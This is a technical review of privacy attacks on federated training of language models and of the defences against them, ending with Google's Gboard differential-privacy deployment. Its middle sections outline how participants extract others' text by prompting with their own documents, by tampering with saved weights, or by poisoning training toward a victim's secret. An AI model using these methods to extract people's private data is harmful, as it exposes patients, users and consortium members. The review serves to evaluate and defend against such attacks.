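For comparison, Shrikanth and colleagues ran DAGER, FILM and SOMP on the same updates. None recovered any sentence exactly, even when the total number of tokens was below the hidden dimension. Exact recovery gives no credit for a sentence with one word missing, so this result makes the methods look worse than they are.

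DAGER almost always misses a token here, because it finds only tokens that the model used as input, and the last token is never used as input. A run can therefore recover 15 of 16 tokens and still count as a failure. Shrikanth and colleagues also stopped each DAGER search after 10 million candidates. If a search reached that limit, they discarded any unfinished sentences and scored the run as zero.

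FILM was built to recover one sentence from a batch, and it relies heavily on what the model has memorised. In this comparison it was tested on recovering all the sentences, using public models that had no extra training on the private text.

Shrikanth and colleagues give no specific reason for SOMP's score of zero for exact matches. They had no access to the original code and wrote their own version from the published description. Li and Li found that SOMP recovers meaningful text from batches of 128, but they measured overlap with the original text, so their result is consistent with a zero for exact matches.

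Overlap scores are a fairer comparison, and the new attack also did better on them in almost every test. Its lead seems real, but it is smaller than the gap between 80% and zero suggests.

### What stops the attack

The full attack works only on models with parallel-residual blocks, such as Pythia and GPT-J, where the feed-forward layer runs alongside attention instead of after it. In the first block, the feed-forward layer's input for each word therefore depends only on that word, so the attacker can calculate it without knowing the sentence. In GPT-2 and Mistral, attention runs first and mixes information from other words into that input.

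A reduced version of the attack, which does not use the feed-forward layer, did much worse on those models. Across 12 tests on GPT-2 with 2,208 sentences in total, it accepted 57, of which 38 were correct. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 7 of 32 short film-review texts.

The participants in these experiments also trained all of the model's weights, without dropout. If they had trained only LoRA adapters on the attention layers, this attack would have no word list to start from, though Shrikanth and colleagues didn't test that.

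Another obstacle is how the server applies the updates. The formula for G assumes that the server subtracts the average gradient. With Adam, a common training method that rescales every entry of the gradient, recovery fell to zero. In the first round, Adam divides each entry by roughly its own size, which leaves little more than its sign. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for Adam might still work. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, should be easier to undo. A participant who kept three consecutive models could calculate the previous step and subtract it.

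Taking several local training steps didn't help the defender in any of the 20 combinations of step count and learning rate that the researchers tried. Clipping didn't help either. The attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences, because clipping shrinks a participant's whole gradient by one factor and the attack already estimates the scale of each sentence.

Adding random noise to participants' gradients worked much better, and the attack recovered nothing exactly at any noise level tested. But the attack's word test requires a very close match, so even slight noise may make it reject correct sentences. DAGER's strict threshold caused the same problem until TIGER replaced it with a distance. Kalikman and colleagues warn more generally that the failure of existing attacks under noise may understate the real risk. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much noise is enough.

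Against this attack the server can add the noise after computing the sum, because the other participants see only the noisy model.

### How much a large cohort helps

This kind of attack is harder when more users contribute to the combined update. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) found that, with federated averaging and more than 20 users, each round's combined update contained less than 0.1% of the information in one user's image dataset. Melis and colleagues found that their attacks on image models weakened beyond about a dozen participants, although with 30 participants they could still often identify who wrote which reviews. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, notes that gradient inversion by participants becomes much less effective with more participants and larger batches.

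By a rough estimate, a phone fleet's combined update covers about ten times as many tokens as the largest test of the new attack. If each of the 6,500 phones in a round of Xu and colleagues' keyboard training contributes 100 tokens, the combined update covers 650,000. Shrikanth and colleagues tested at most 65,536, and recovery was already close to zero at the largest sizes.

The assumption of 100 tokens is probably low. In the Gboard training described in *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), 100 words would fill a single batch of ten ten-word sequences. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) reports 400 sentences per phone. At about four words per sentence, 6,500 phones would contribute more than 10 million words. The keyboard model is also much smaller than GPT-J, and it is a recurrent network, so it has none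 of the transformer layers that the attack uses.

A phone doesn't normally receive two models in a row, either. In Xu and colleagues' next-word models, the shortest gap between a phone's turns ranged from 54 to 909 rounds, depending on the language. Someone with many phones could get around this. The German model had an estimated 3.24 million phones available, so a person who controlled 1,000 of them would have about two in an average round. That would be enough to collect nearly every model, but it wouldn't make the sums any smaller or remove the noise that Google adds to them. Google's newer system should prevent this altogether, since phones upload their data once and the training loop, as Daly and colleagues describe it, runs entirely on the server.

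Simulations suggest that small consortia are much more exposed, though nobody has reported such an attack on a working federation. A hospital in a consortium typically receives every model and may have only a few fellow members. If four other hospitals each train GPT-J on eight 300-token notes per round, the sum of their updates covers 9,600 tokens, or 2.3 times the hidden dimension, which is within the range where the attack recovered most short sentences. However, the notes are three times as long as the emails on which the attack's precision fell to two thirds, so brief entries are probably at greater risk than full notes. If each hospital trains on 1,000 such notes before sending an update, the sum covers 1.2 million tokens and this attack would probably recover very little.

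Differential privacy at the level of whole participants, the defence that worked best in the tests, is hard for a small consortium to use. When Melis and colleagues tried it with so few participants, the model failed to learn. Phone fleets can tolerate the noise it adds, but their large cohorts already make one participant's text harder to pick out of the combined update.

The combined update still doesn't show which member of a consortium a recovered sentence came from, unless the text itself reveals it. But *SRATTA* (Marchand, Loeb and colleagues, 2023) showed that a participant can group records recovered from securely aggregated models by owner, in federations of 2 to 50 members. One identifiable record could then reveal the source of all the others in its group. The attack requires a simpler model whose first layer takes in the whole record at once, and records that never repeat, so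 it doesn't directly apply to language models.

An attacker can exploit consecutive models even without gradient inversion. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of two successive models so that prompting would extract more of the other participants' text.

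## Getting other people's data out of the finished model

A participant can also look for other people's data by prompting the finished model instead of using the gradients. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and prompting them with the words that came before a memorised passage can make them reproduce it. If several courts train a model together, a clerk at one of them could type the opening of a judgment and see whether the model continues with a name from another court's files.

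### Prompting with one's own documents

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simple Yet Effective* on Chinese legal texts split among five simulated participants, who fine-tuned a shared model with LoRA for ten rounds. The attacker followed the protocol and used only the finished model and their own documents, in which personal details were labelled.

The attack works because legal documents repeat the same phrases. If one of the attacker's judgments reads "the defendant Li Na, born on 3 May 1980, lives at", the words "born on" and "lives at" probably precede other people's details in other courts' files. Hu and colleagues tried three strategies:

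- The attacker collects the 50 tokens before each personal detail in their own documents and prompts the model with each of these openings 15 times.
- The attacker adds every shorter version of the openings and starts with those that occur most often.
- Before prompting, the attacker fine-tunes a private copy of the model on pairs of common openings and personal details, so that it responds with such details more readily.

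With the 50-token openings alone, the attacker recovered between 20% and 31% of one victim's details, depending on which of five models the participants had trained. Trying frequent openings first didn't recover more details for the same number of prompts, but about half of the details it found on Qwen, one of the models, were new. Extra fine-tuning raised the rate on Qwen from 23% to 28% and made almost no difference on another model, Baichuan2. The attacker reached the highest rate, 56.6%, by using all 3 million openings, of every length, on the fine-tuned Qwen.

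That figure is the share of details the attacker found, 5,018 out of 8,870 distinct details that occurred in the victim's files but not in the attacker's. Only a tiny share of the model's answers were right. With 15 answers per opening, the attacker had to collect about 45 million answers, or 9,000 for each detail found, and nothing marked the right ones. A detail counted as found if it appeared at the start of any answer, whoever the prompt was about, so Li Na's birthday could count even if the attacker never learned that it was hers.

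Addresses, birthdays and names leaked most. The attack recovered no medication records, probably because only exact matches counted and these records are long.

### Memorised or guessed?

A model can produce many real birthdays without having memorised any. Sixty years contain only about 22,000 dates, and the attacker had millions of tries. Hu and colleagues therefore ran the same prompts on the models as they were before federated training. The table shows how many of the victim's details came out of each version:

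| Model and openings | Before and after training | Only after | Only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 50 tokens | 1,801 | 682 | 518 |
| Qwen, all lengths | 4,611 | 554 | 308 |
| Baichuan2, 50 tokens | 2,161 | 407 | 405 |

Most of the details were available before the victim had contributed anything. On Baichuan2, the attacker obtained 407 details only after federated training and 405 only before it. Hu and colleagues treat the details in the "only after" column as memorised during federated training. Some probably were, but the answers are randomly sampled, so two runs on the same model would also differ. Even if all 554 new details in the second row were memorised, they would be only 6% of the 8,870.

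When Hu and colleagues replaced every labelled detail in the training data with asterisks and trained Qwen again, the number recovered barely fell, from 2,034 to 2,017. They suggest this is because the labels missed some details and the original models had already seen these public court documents.

To rule out the second explanation, they tested two models that they say had no pretraining on Chinese legal documents. After a single round of federated training, the attack recovered 23% and 26% of the details. This makes earlier exposure less likely, but one round may also be enough for a model to learn what Chinese names and addresses look like and guess them. The experiment shows that a participant can generate many details from another's files, but not that joint training exposed over half of them.

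### Memorisation within and between participants

Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure whose text a model reproduces. They split each training text into an opening and a continuation, prompt the model with participant j's openings, and compare its answers with participant k's continuations:

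M(j→k) = (openings from j that produce text resembling k's) / (openings tested from j)

This measures memorisation within a participant when j and k are the same, and between participants when they differ. Memorisation between participants is the more direct danger because j already has the openings. For example, if 12 of 4,000 openings from hospital A make the model produce text like hospital B's, M(A→B) is 0.3%.

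Udsa and colleagues used a plagiarism detector to decide what counts as resembling. It looks for exact copies, paraphrases and shared ideas. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three participants for three rounds, and also trained it centrally on the same data. These are the percentages of openings that triggered a match:

| Task | Within | Between | Any match, federated | Any match, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
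| Summarisation | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Dialogue | 1.53 | 1.45 | 3.99 | 3.42 |
| Question answering | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.92 | 2.15 |
| Classification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for classification mean little, because the model's answers were typically one token long, which is too short for the detector. In dialogue, it hardly mattered whose openings the researchers used. One participant's openings matched another's text slightly more often than that participant's own, which suggests that some of the matches were stock phrases.

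Federated training led to less memorisation than central training in one task and more in two. An earlier study found that federated training reduced memorisation in a small next-word model, but that study used artificial phrases planted in the data. Udsa and colleagues suspect that ordinary text is memorised differently from planted phrases.

### LoRA reduces memorisation

In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) added 1,304 real medical records to the training data of three participants, who were fine-tuning models to answer medical questions. They repeated 30% of the records ten times. After five rounds, they prompted each model with up to 500 tokens of a record and checked whether it produced the next 50.

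LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten compared with training all the weights, with little loss of accuracy. The benefit varied between models and was much smaller for Mistral 7B than for Llama 2 7B. Bossy and colleagues tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but tested the largest only in central training. Unlike Udsa and colleagues, they generally found less memorisation in federated than in central training, though Llama 2 7B was a slight exception.

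Why LoRA helps is still unclear. One idea is that small matrices can capture what many records have in common but have little room for the wording of each. The effect of the rank r fits this explanation. Bossy and colleagues measured it on Llama 3.2 3B in central training:

| LoRA rank | Exact copies, single records | Exact copies, repeated records | Near copies, single records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
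| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 1.3% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21% | 2.6% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 49% | 3.5% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.63% | 50% | 4.1% | 53.0% |

A hospital can infer very little about memorisation from the fact that a model was trained with LoRA unless it also knows the rank and how often the records repeat. At rank 256, which gave the best accuracy, the model reproduced almost half of the repeated records word for word.

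Even the result in the top row doesn't guarantee privacy. The model produced near copies of single records about 40 times as often as exact ones, and a copy with a word or two changed may still contain the diagnosis. The test also used only the model's most likely continuation, so an attacker who samples many answers or fine-tunes the model might extract more. A low score describes how one attack performed, whereas differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn. Bossy and colleagues say that LoRA reduces memorisation compared with full fine-tuning but doesn't eliminate it.

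### Making the model remember more

A participant can also tamper with the model to increase the leakage. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* that a model's memorisation of a participant's secrets is strongest just after that participant has trained it, and gradually fades in later rounds. Their attacker saves the models from many rounds, uses the weights to estimate which models had just been trained on sensitive text, and exaggerates the changes in the layers that seem to store that text.

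The researchers planted 200 invented secrets, such as phone and credit card numbers, in Wikipedia text and simulated 700 rounds of training with 100 participants. The attacker knew the words before each secret and had three guesses. On Gemma 2B, the attacker recovered 125 secrets by altering the saved models after training, and 137 by also sending back tampered weights during training. When the server helped by passing on the victims' own models, the number rose to 142, or 71%.

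So an attacker who never interferes with training gets most of the benefit, and the other participants have nothing to detect. An attacker using a phone would have a harder time collecting enough models, because phones rarely take part in training.

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker does interfere with training. The attacker knows what kind of record the victim holds, such as one containing Alice's social security number, but not the number itself. The attacker trains the shared model to avoid wrong numbers where hers would appear. The victim's ordinary training then makes the model more likely to produce the right number, which stands out from the alternatives.

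In their test, one of ten participants was malicious and targeted 100 secrets held by the others. Without the attack, the finished model assigned a probability above 10% to 0 to 23 of the secrets, depending on the model. With the attack, it did so for 97 to 100. At a probability of 10%, an attacker who samples ten answers has about a 65% chance of seeing the secret. The attack hardly changed the models' scores on standard benchmarks, so those scores wouldn't reveal it.

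However, each participant made ten passes over its data in each of 80 rounds, so a victim could train on the same secret 800 times. The attack might be much weaker in the short fine-tuning runs that are common with large models.

### Which defences help

Secure aggregation doesn't prevent these attacks, because the attackers read the model that the server sends to everyone. In Rashid and colleagues' strongest attack, the server passes a victim's own model to the attacker. Secure aggregation would stop that, but the attacker did nearly as well without the victim's model.

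Rashid and colleagues measured several defences on emails from Enron, in which they had found 125 private passages. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Defence | Passages recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 62.4 |
| Homomorphic encryption of updates | 64 | 67.3 |
| Removing personal details | 41 | 55.3 |
| Suppressing neurons linked to private text | 38 | 68.3 |
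| Removing details and suppressing neurons | 29 | 69.5 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 46 | 74.8 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 29 | 87.7 |

Removing personal details worked better here than in the Chinese legal test, even though the software caught the sensitive words in only 47% of the passages. It also takes few resources, and the model predicted text slightly better afterwards. But hospitals can't rely on it alone, because automatic tools miss details and a rare combination of symptoms may identify a patient even with the name removed.

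Rashid and colleagues also recommend removing duplicate texts, but they didn't measure the effect. The LoRA results suggest it could be large, since at rank 256 the model copied repeated records 86 times as often as records that appeared only once. Each hospital can remove duplicates from its own files, but finding a letter held by two hospitals would require a way to compare their records privately.

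The attacker recovered 29 of 125 passages from a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 2, which is surprisingly many. Suppose a secret is a seven-digit number that occurs in one email. A model trained without that email would produce the number within three guesses about 3 times in 10 million. With ε = 2, the guarantee allows at most 7.4 times that chance, plus δ, which would be about 1 in 2,000 for a participant with 1,000 training examples. Over half of the passages occurred more than once, which weakens a guarantee that covers single examples. The original model may also have been able to produce some of them already, or the stated ε may not cover all 700 rounds. Whatever the reason, the result doesn't show that an attacker can break a correctly calculated guarantee by tampering with the weights afterwards.

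Al Mamun and colleagues claim to get around differential privacy. With noise in training, their poisoned model never produced the secret directly, so they scored candidate numbers by how much more probable the model made each one than similar numbers. The true number ranked first only when the noise was so weak that ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to get around. At ε = 10 it was only in the top 100, and its score was below average, which suggests that the list had at most a few hundred candidates out of the billion possible nine-digit numbers.

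Their test does show how much the noise raises the loss. For GPT-2 trained on a modest dataset, the loss was 4.8 at ε = 10, compared with 0.7 when there was almost no noise.

### When is a model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a trained model still contains personal data, anyone who runs it or passes it on has legal duties towards the people in the training data.

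The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, set out a test for anonymity in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, even by accident. Anyone applying the test has to consider all the means that the developer "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. In a consortium, "another person" would presumably include the other members, who have the full model and documents that make good prompts.

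The EDPB sets no numerical limit. National authorities decide case by case, using the developer's documentation, which can include the steps taken to prevent extraction and the results of attack tests. Bossy and colleagues' best model copied 0.03% of single records exactly, which might look insignificant, but it nearly copied 1.3%, and an authority could use that figure instead. Unreliable answers are not a complete defence either, since the EDPB notes that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate.

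Whether a model contains personal data also matters to a hospital that uses a model others have trained. If it does, the hospital should check that the developers didn't process the data unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful, but it still covers any patient data the hospital enters.

The Opinion is about finished models. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) also cover updates in their joint *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025). They warn against assuming that either the data exchanged during training or the resulting model is anonymous, and call for technical and legal analysis of both. A federation therefore can't avoid data protection law just by keeping the original records where they are.

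## Google's keyboard models trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits every attack on a finished model, which removing personal details or training with LoRA does not. Google has used it on Gboard since 2020, and by February 2024 it had launched more than 30 Gboard language models with a formal guarantee, in at least 15 countries. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, called this the largest known deployment of user-level differential privacy. The models suggest the next word or rank possible words as someone types. They have 1.3 to 6.4 million parameters, which makes them small enough to train on phones.

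### Clipping and noise

Under user-level privacy, training has to produce nearly the same model whether or not it includes the data on Anna's phone. Federated averaging helps because her phone sends the server one update per round, computed from all the text it uses in that round. The server has to limit how much that update can change the sum of the phones' updates, and add enough noise to hide a change of that size.

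Clipping provides the limit. If an update Δ is longer than a fixed length L, the phone shrinks it to that length:

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, L / ‖Δ‖)

With L = 2, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6). An update of length 1 stays as it is. The server adds up the clipped updates of m phones, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zL to every entry of the sum, where z is the noise multiplier, and divides by m.

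Anna's update moves the sum by at most L, so her privacy depends on z. The model's quality depends on the noise in the average, which is proportional to z/m. A company with enough phones can therefore strengthen privacy without hurting the model by raising z and m together. Xu and colleagues tested this on several Gboard languages by comparing 500 phones per round at z = 0.54 with 6,500 at z = 7, which gives nearly the same ratio. The models trained with more phones per round were as good or slightly better.

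Setting the clipping limit too low discards much of what the phones learned, and setting it too high adds more noise. Xu and colleagues tried adjusting the limit automatically during training, but their German model made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. A fixed limit worked about as well or slightly better, and similar values suited all the languages.

This method, which adds fresh noise in every round, is called DP-FedAvg. Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, used it for the first consumer-scale next-word model trained with both federated learning and differential privacy. They checked that the model didn't memorise planted phrases, but gave no formal guarantee because they couldn't choose phones at random.

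### Why the usual accounting fails on phones

A strong guarantee for DP-FedAvg relies on the chance that a given phone wasn't in the cohort. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the server picks k of n participants uniformly at random, it can multiply the noise by k/n and keep the same guarantee for that round. In Spain, where Google estimated that 4.21 million phones were available, a cohort of 6,500 would allow noise about 650 times smaller.

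But each phone determines when it connects, typically while charging. If Anna charges her phone at eleven every night, someone who knows this can narrow down the rounds it could have joined. The number of available phones also changes during the day. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) gives the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when exactly 1,000 are available. The server can take all of them, so the selection isn't random, or stop training until more connect.

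Researchers had proposed letting phones choose random times to check in. According to McMahan and Thakurta, this would have required complex changes to Google's system and still needed a large number of available phones.

### Adding noise and taking some of it back

Kairouz and colleagues avoided random selection with an algorithm called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader). The model after each round is the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far, so an error in one round does little harm if a later round corrects it. The server can therefore add noise in one round and subtract some of it later.

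Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, describe a simple version in which the server subtracts a fixed fraction of the previous round's fresh noise. Take a fraction of one half and call the fresh noise in four rounds e₁ to e₄:

| Round | Noise the server adds | Noise in the model so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e₁ | e₁ |
| 2 | e₂ − ½e₁ | e₂ + ½e₁ |
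| 3 | e₃ − ½e₂ | e₃ + ½e₂ + ½e₁ |
| 4 | e₄ − ½e₃ | e₄ + ½e₃ + ½e₂ + ½e₁ |

If each fresh draw has variance 1, the noise in the final model has variance 1 + 3 × ¼ = 1.75. With independent noise in each round, the variance would be 4.

The cancellation also helps an attacker who has every version of the model. Suppose Anna's phone joins in round 1 with the update a, which the attacker sees as a + e₁. Adding half of this to the output of round 2 removes e₁ and leaves ½a + e₂, along with the other phones' updates. This gives the attacker a second copy of Anna's update, at half strength and with fresh noise. Repeating the step gives copies at a quarter and an eighth of full strength.

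How much the attacker can learn depends on the sum of the squared strengths, 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 = 1.33, so the fresh noise needs 1.33 times the variance to give the same guarantee as independent noise. The noise in the final model then has variance 1.33 × 1.75 = 2.3, still much less than 4.

The advantage grows with the length of training. Over 2,000 rounds in which each phone takes part once, subtracting about 98% of the previous noise keeps the final variance to about 45 by Pillutla and colleagues' formula, compared with 2,000 for independent noise.

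Google's first version of DP-FTRL arranged the noise in a binary tree, drawing it for blocks of rounds as well as for single rounds. To get the total after three rounds, the server added the noisy sum for rounds 1 and 2 to the noisy update for round 3, so the total contained two draws instead of three. Over 2,000 rounds, no total contained more than ten draws. Each update belonged to several blocks, so each draw had to be larger than it would have been without the tree. The privacy guarantee holds whatever order the phones arrive in.

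In February 2022, McMahan and Thakurta announced a Spanish next-word model trained with differential privacy. The model had 1.3 million parameters and trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round. As far as they knew, it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal privacy guarantee, and it was better than the DP-FedAvg model it replaced.

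### Keeping a phone's turns apart

If Anna's phone takes part more than once, the attacker's views of its updates can reinforce each other. Suppose it sends the same update in rounds 1 and 4 of the four-round example. The strengths of the four views are then 1, ½, ¼ and 1⅛, and their squares add up to 2.6. If it takes part in rounds 1 and 2 instead, the strengths are 1, 1½, ¾ and ⅜, and their squares add up to 4.0. Anna therefore loses about 50% more privacy if her phone returns immediately than if it waits until round 4.

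A longer gap also limits the number of turns. In 2,000 rounds, a phone that waits at least 500 rounds between turns can take part at most four times. Google enforces a gap with a timer on the phone. For the Spanish model, Xu and colleagues lengthened the timer from 24 to 144 hours, and the shortest gap rose from 313 to 526 rounds. The longest possible gap was about 647 rounds, because after that many the server would have used every available phone once. In Portugal, with only 830,000 phones, the longest possible gap was about 127 rounds and the actual gap was 54.

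### Bands and buffers

Later versions of DP-FTRL use better cancellation patterns than the tree. In a banded pattern, the attacker stops getting extra views of an update after a set number of rounds. If the band is 400 rounds wide and each phone waits at least 400 rounds between turns, the attacker's views of one of its updates never overlap with the views of another.

This pattern needs a lot of memory because the server has to store noise from as many past rounds as the band is wide. For a model with 6.4 million parameters, 400 rounds of noise take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Google also has to choose the width before training, when it can only guess how long the gaps will be. For one Spanish model, it chose 400 rounds, but the actual gap was 296 rounds.

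*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) adapted a pattern called BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz) to phones that take part repeatedly. The server keeps only a few running totals of past noise, which fade at different rates, and subtracts a weighted mix of them in each round. Four totals were enough for Gboard, and they take up about 100 megabytes for the same model.

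In a simulation on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, where the researchers knew the gap and the number of rounds exactly, the banded pattern and BLT performed almost equally well. At ε = 2, the banded model predicted 23.2% of next words correctly, the best BLT model 23.1% and the tree model 22.5%. BLT's practical advantage is that its performance drops less when the gap or the number of rounds differs from the plan.

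### From ρ to ε

Google reports its budgets in zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, as well as in ε and δ. A training procedure A satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one phone's data and every α > 1,

R_α(A(D), A(D′)) ≤ ρα

Here R_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

R_α(P, Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α]

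E is the average over results x drawn from Q. A larger α gives more weight to results that are much more likely under P than under Q. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ that hides a shift of length s, ρ is s²/(2σ²). The combined budget of separate training runs is the sum of their ρ values.

To convert ρ to ε, consider how much likelier a particular result is with Anna's data than without it. The logarithm of this ratio is the privacy loss. Under Gaussian noise it follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so the chance that it exceeds ρ + t is at most e^(−t²/4ρ). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for t gives

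ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

The 2022 Spanish model had ρ = 0.81. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives ε of about 9.4. Xu and Zhang report ε = 8.9, from a tighter calculation.

For example, suppose a seven-digit number occurs only on Anna's phone, and an attacker would have a 1 in 10 million chance of guessing it from a model trained without her data. Since e^8.9 is about 7,300, the guarantee limits this chance to about 1 in 1,400 when her data are included. Using ρ and the shape of Gaussian noise directly lowers the limit to about 1 in 23,000. Without clipping and noise there would be no limit, and the model might complete the number.

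The guarantee covers the data on a single phone, so it is weaker if Anna has two phones with the same messages, or if everyone in her family has typed the same alarm code. For k phones that share a secret, ρ grows by a factor of k², so for three phones the Spanish model's 0.81 becomes 7.3. The guarantee also doesn't stop a model from learning what many people type, which is the purpose of training it.

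### What the models achieved

Xu and colleagues extended DP-FTRL to many more languages in 2023, again with 6,500 phones per round. The smallest budget was ρ = 0.25 (ε = 4.49). These are some of the next-word models:

| Language | Phones available | Rounds | Most turns per phone | ρ | Change in accuracy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | +12.5% | Word-sequence counts |
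| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | +7.8% | Word-sequence counts |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | +0.5% | 2022 private model |
| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | +0.1% | Non-private neural network |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | +0.3% | Non-private neural network |

The large improvements came from replacing simple models that only count word sequences. The private models roughly matched Google's earlier non-private neural networks, although people typing US English chose the suggested words 0.4% less often. The model for Portugal had the weakest guarantee (ε = 13.69) because its small population meant each phone took part in training up to eight times.

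In 2024 Google launched a model for Brazil with ε = 0.994, which Xu and Zhang describe as the first announced guarantee below 1 for a model trained directly on user data. Training took 2,000 rounds over 14 days, with more than 12,000 phones in each round, and each phone took part at most twice. In Spain, replacing the tree-based noise pattern with a newer one reduced ε from 5.37 to 3.42 without adding phones to the rounds.

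McMahan and colleagues then compared BLT with the older patterns on real phones. The models ranked possible words during typing, and the accuracy figures come from phones that weren't used for training:

| Language and rounds | Noise pattern | ρ | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain), 1,280 | Banded | 0.29 | 4.82 | 14.07% |
| | BLT | 0.16 | 3.46 | 13.98% |
| Indonesian, 2,350 | Tree | 0.94 | 9.29 | 5.80% |
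| | BLT | 0.20 | 3.93 | 5.87% |
| Portuguese (Portugal), 430 | Tree | 1.33 | 11.27 | 13.58% |
| | BLT | 1.11 | 10.19 | 13.76% |

BLT gave stronger privacy guarantees in all three languages at similar accuracy. The gain in Portugal was small because phones still had to take part again after about 90 rounds. Increasing the cohort there from 3,000 to 6,000 phones and stopping after 320 rounds reduced ε to 8.19.

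By May 2025, Google had replaced the last Gboard language models trained with federated learning but without differential privacy. The privacy guarantees still varied widely, with ε ranging from 1.23 for Brazilian Portuguese to 11.58 for Mexican Spanish among the models launched with BLT.

### Pretraining on web text and synthetic text

A model pretrained on public text needs fewer rounds of training on private text, so each phone takes part less often. Xu and colleagues pretrained their models on C4, a public collection of web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training. Half of the collection was enough, because more pretraining brought less and less benefit.

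Web pages don't read much like text messages, so Google also used large language models to select and write more suitable training text. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes three kinds of prompt, used to pick out web text on topics people would discuss on their phones, turn articles into chats, and invent conversations from scenarios such as someone messaging their family. None of this required access to users' text.

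Pretraining on the synthetic text instead of ordinary web text improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 10%, for example, to about 12.3%. After private training on real phones, however, accuracy was only slightly higher than with web pretraining. The model apparently learned little from the synthetic text that it would not have learned from users' typing anyway. Training was also faster, but Xu and Zhang found that private training still improved the model significantly.

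Google also uses small private models to improve large ones that can't train on phones. It fine-tunes a small keyboard model with differential privacy and uses its scores to estimate which synthetic examples resemble real typing. Google then gives those examples more weight when it fine-tunes the large model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. The small model's privacy guarantee extends to the large model, because further processing of a differentially private result can't weaken the guarantee as long as that processing uses no more private data.

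Two research methods, PrE-Text and POPri, also use private phone data to guide the generation of synthetic text. In PrE-Text, a server sends sample texts to phones, each phone votes for the samples closest to its own text, and the server generates more texts like those with the most votes. In POPri, phones score the samples, and the server uses the scores to train the model that generates them. Both methods add noise to the phones' feedback to give a privacy guarantee. The large model stays on the server, and the phones only evaluate short texts.

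### Whom the noise protects

Gboard's server adds noise in every round, so the differential privacy guarantee covers every model the server produces, not just the final one. The guarantee therefore protects users from people who install the keyboard, phone owners who save successive models, and engineers who inspect a model between rounds.

Differential privacy doesn't protect users from a server that reads their individual updates before adding the noise. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model with this kind of access. They recovered the words a person had typed with high accuracy and reconstructed their order well enough to read the sentences. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did little to stop the attack.

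Xu and colleagues made the first step of such an attack easier by using separate input and output embeddings, which expose the word list. They chose separate embeddings because models that share one matrix for both were hard to fine-tune after pretraining.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* explains that Google gave priority to adding noise on the server because many more people can attack a released model than can access the server. This is reasonable, but users have to trust Google to add the noise correctly. Secure aggregation with distributed noise would reduce the need for trust, but in July 2025 Xu and Zhang still described the keyboard system as having a trusted server.

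### Is an ε near 10 meaningful?

Google follows a guide that sorts differential privacy guarantees into three tiers: strong (ε up to 1), reasonable (ε up to 10), and a third tier for any finite ε. The 2022 Spanish model is in the second tier, and the models for Portugal in 2023 and Mexico in 2025 are in the third.

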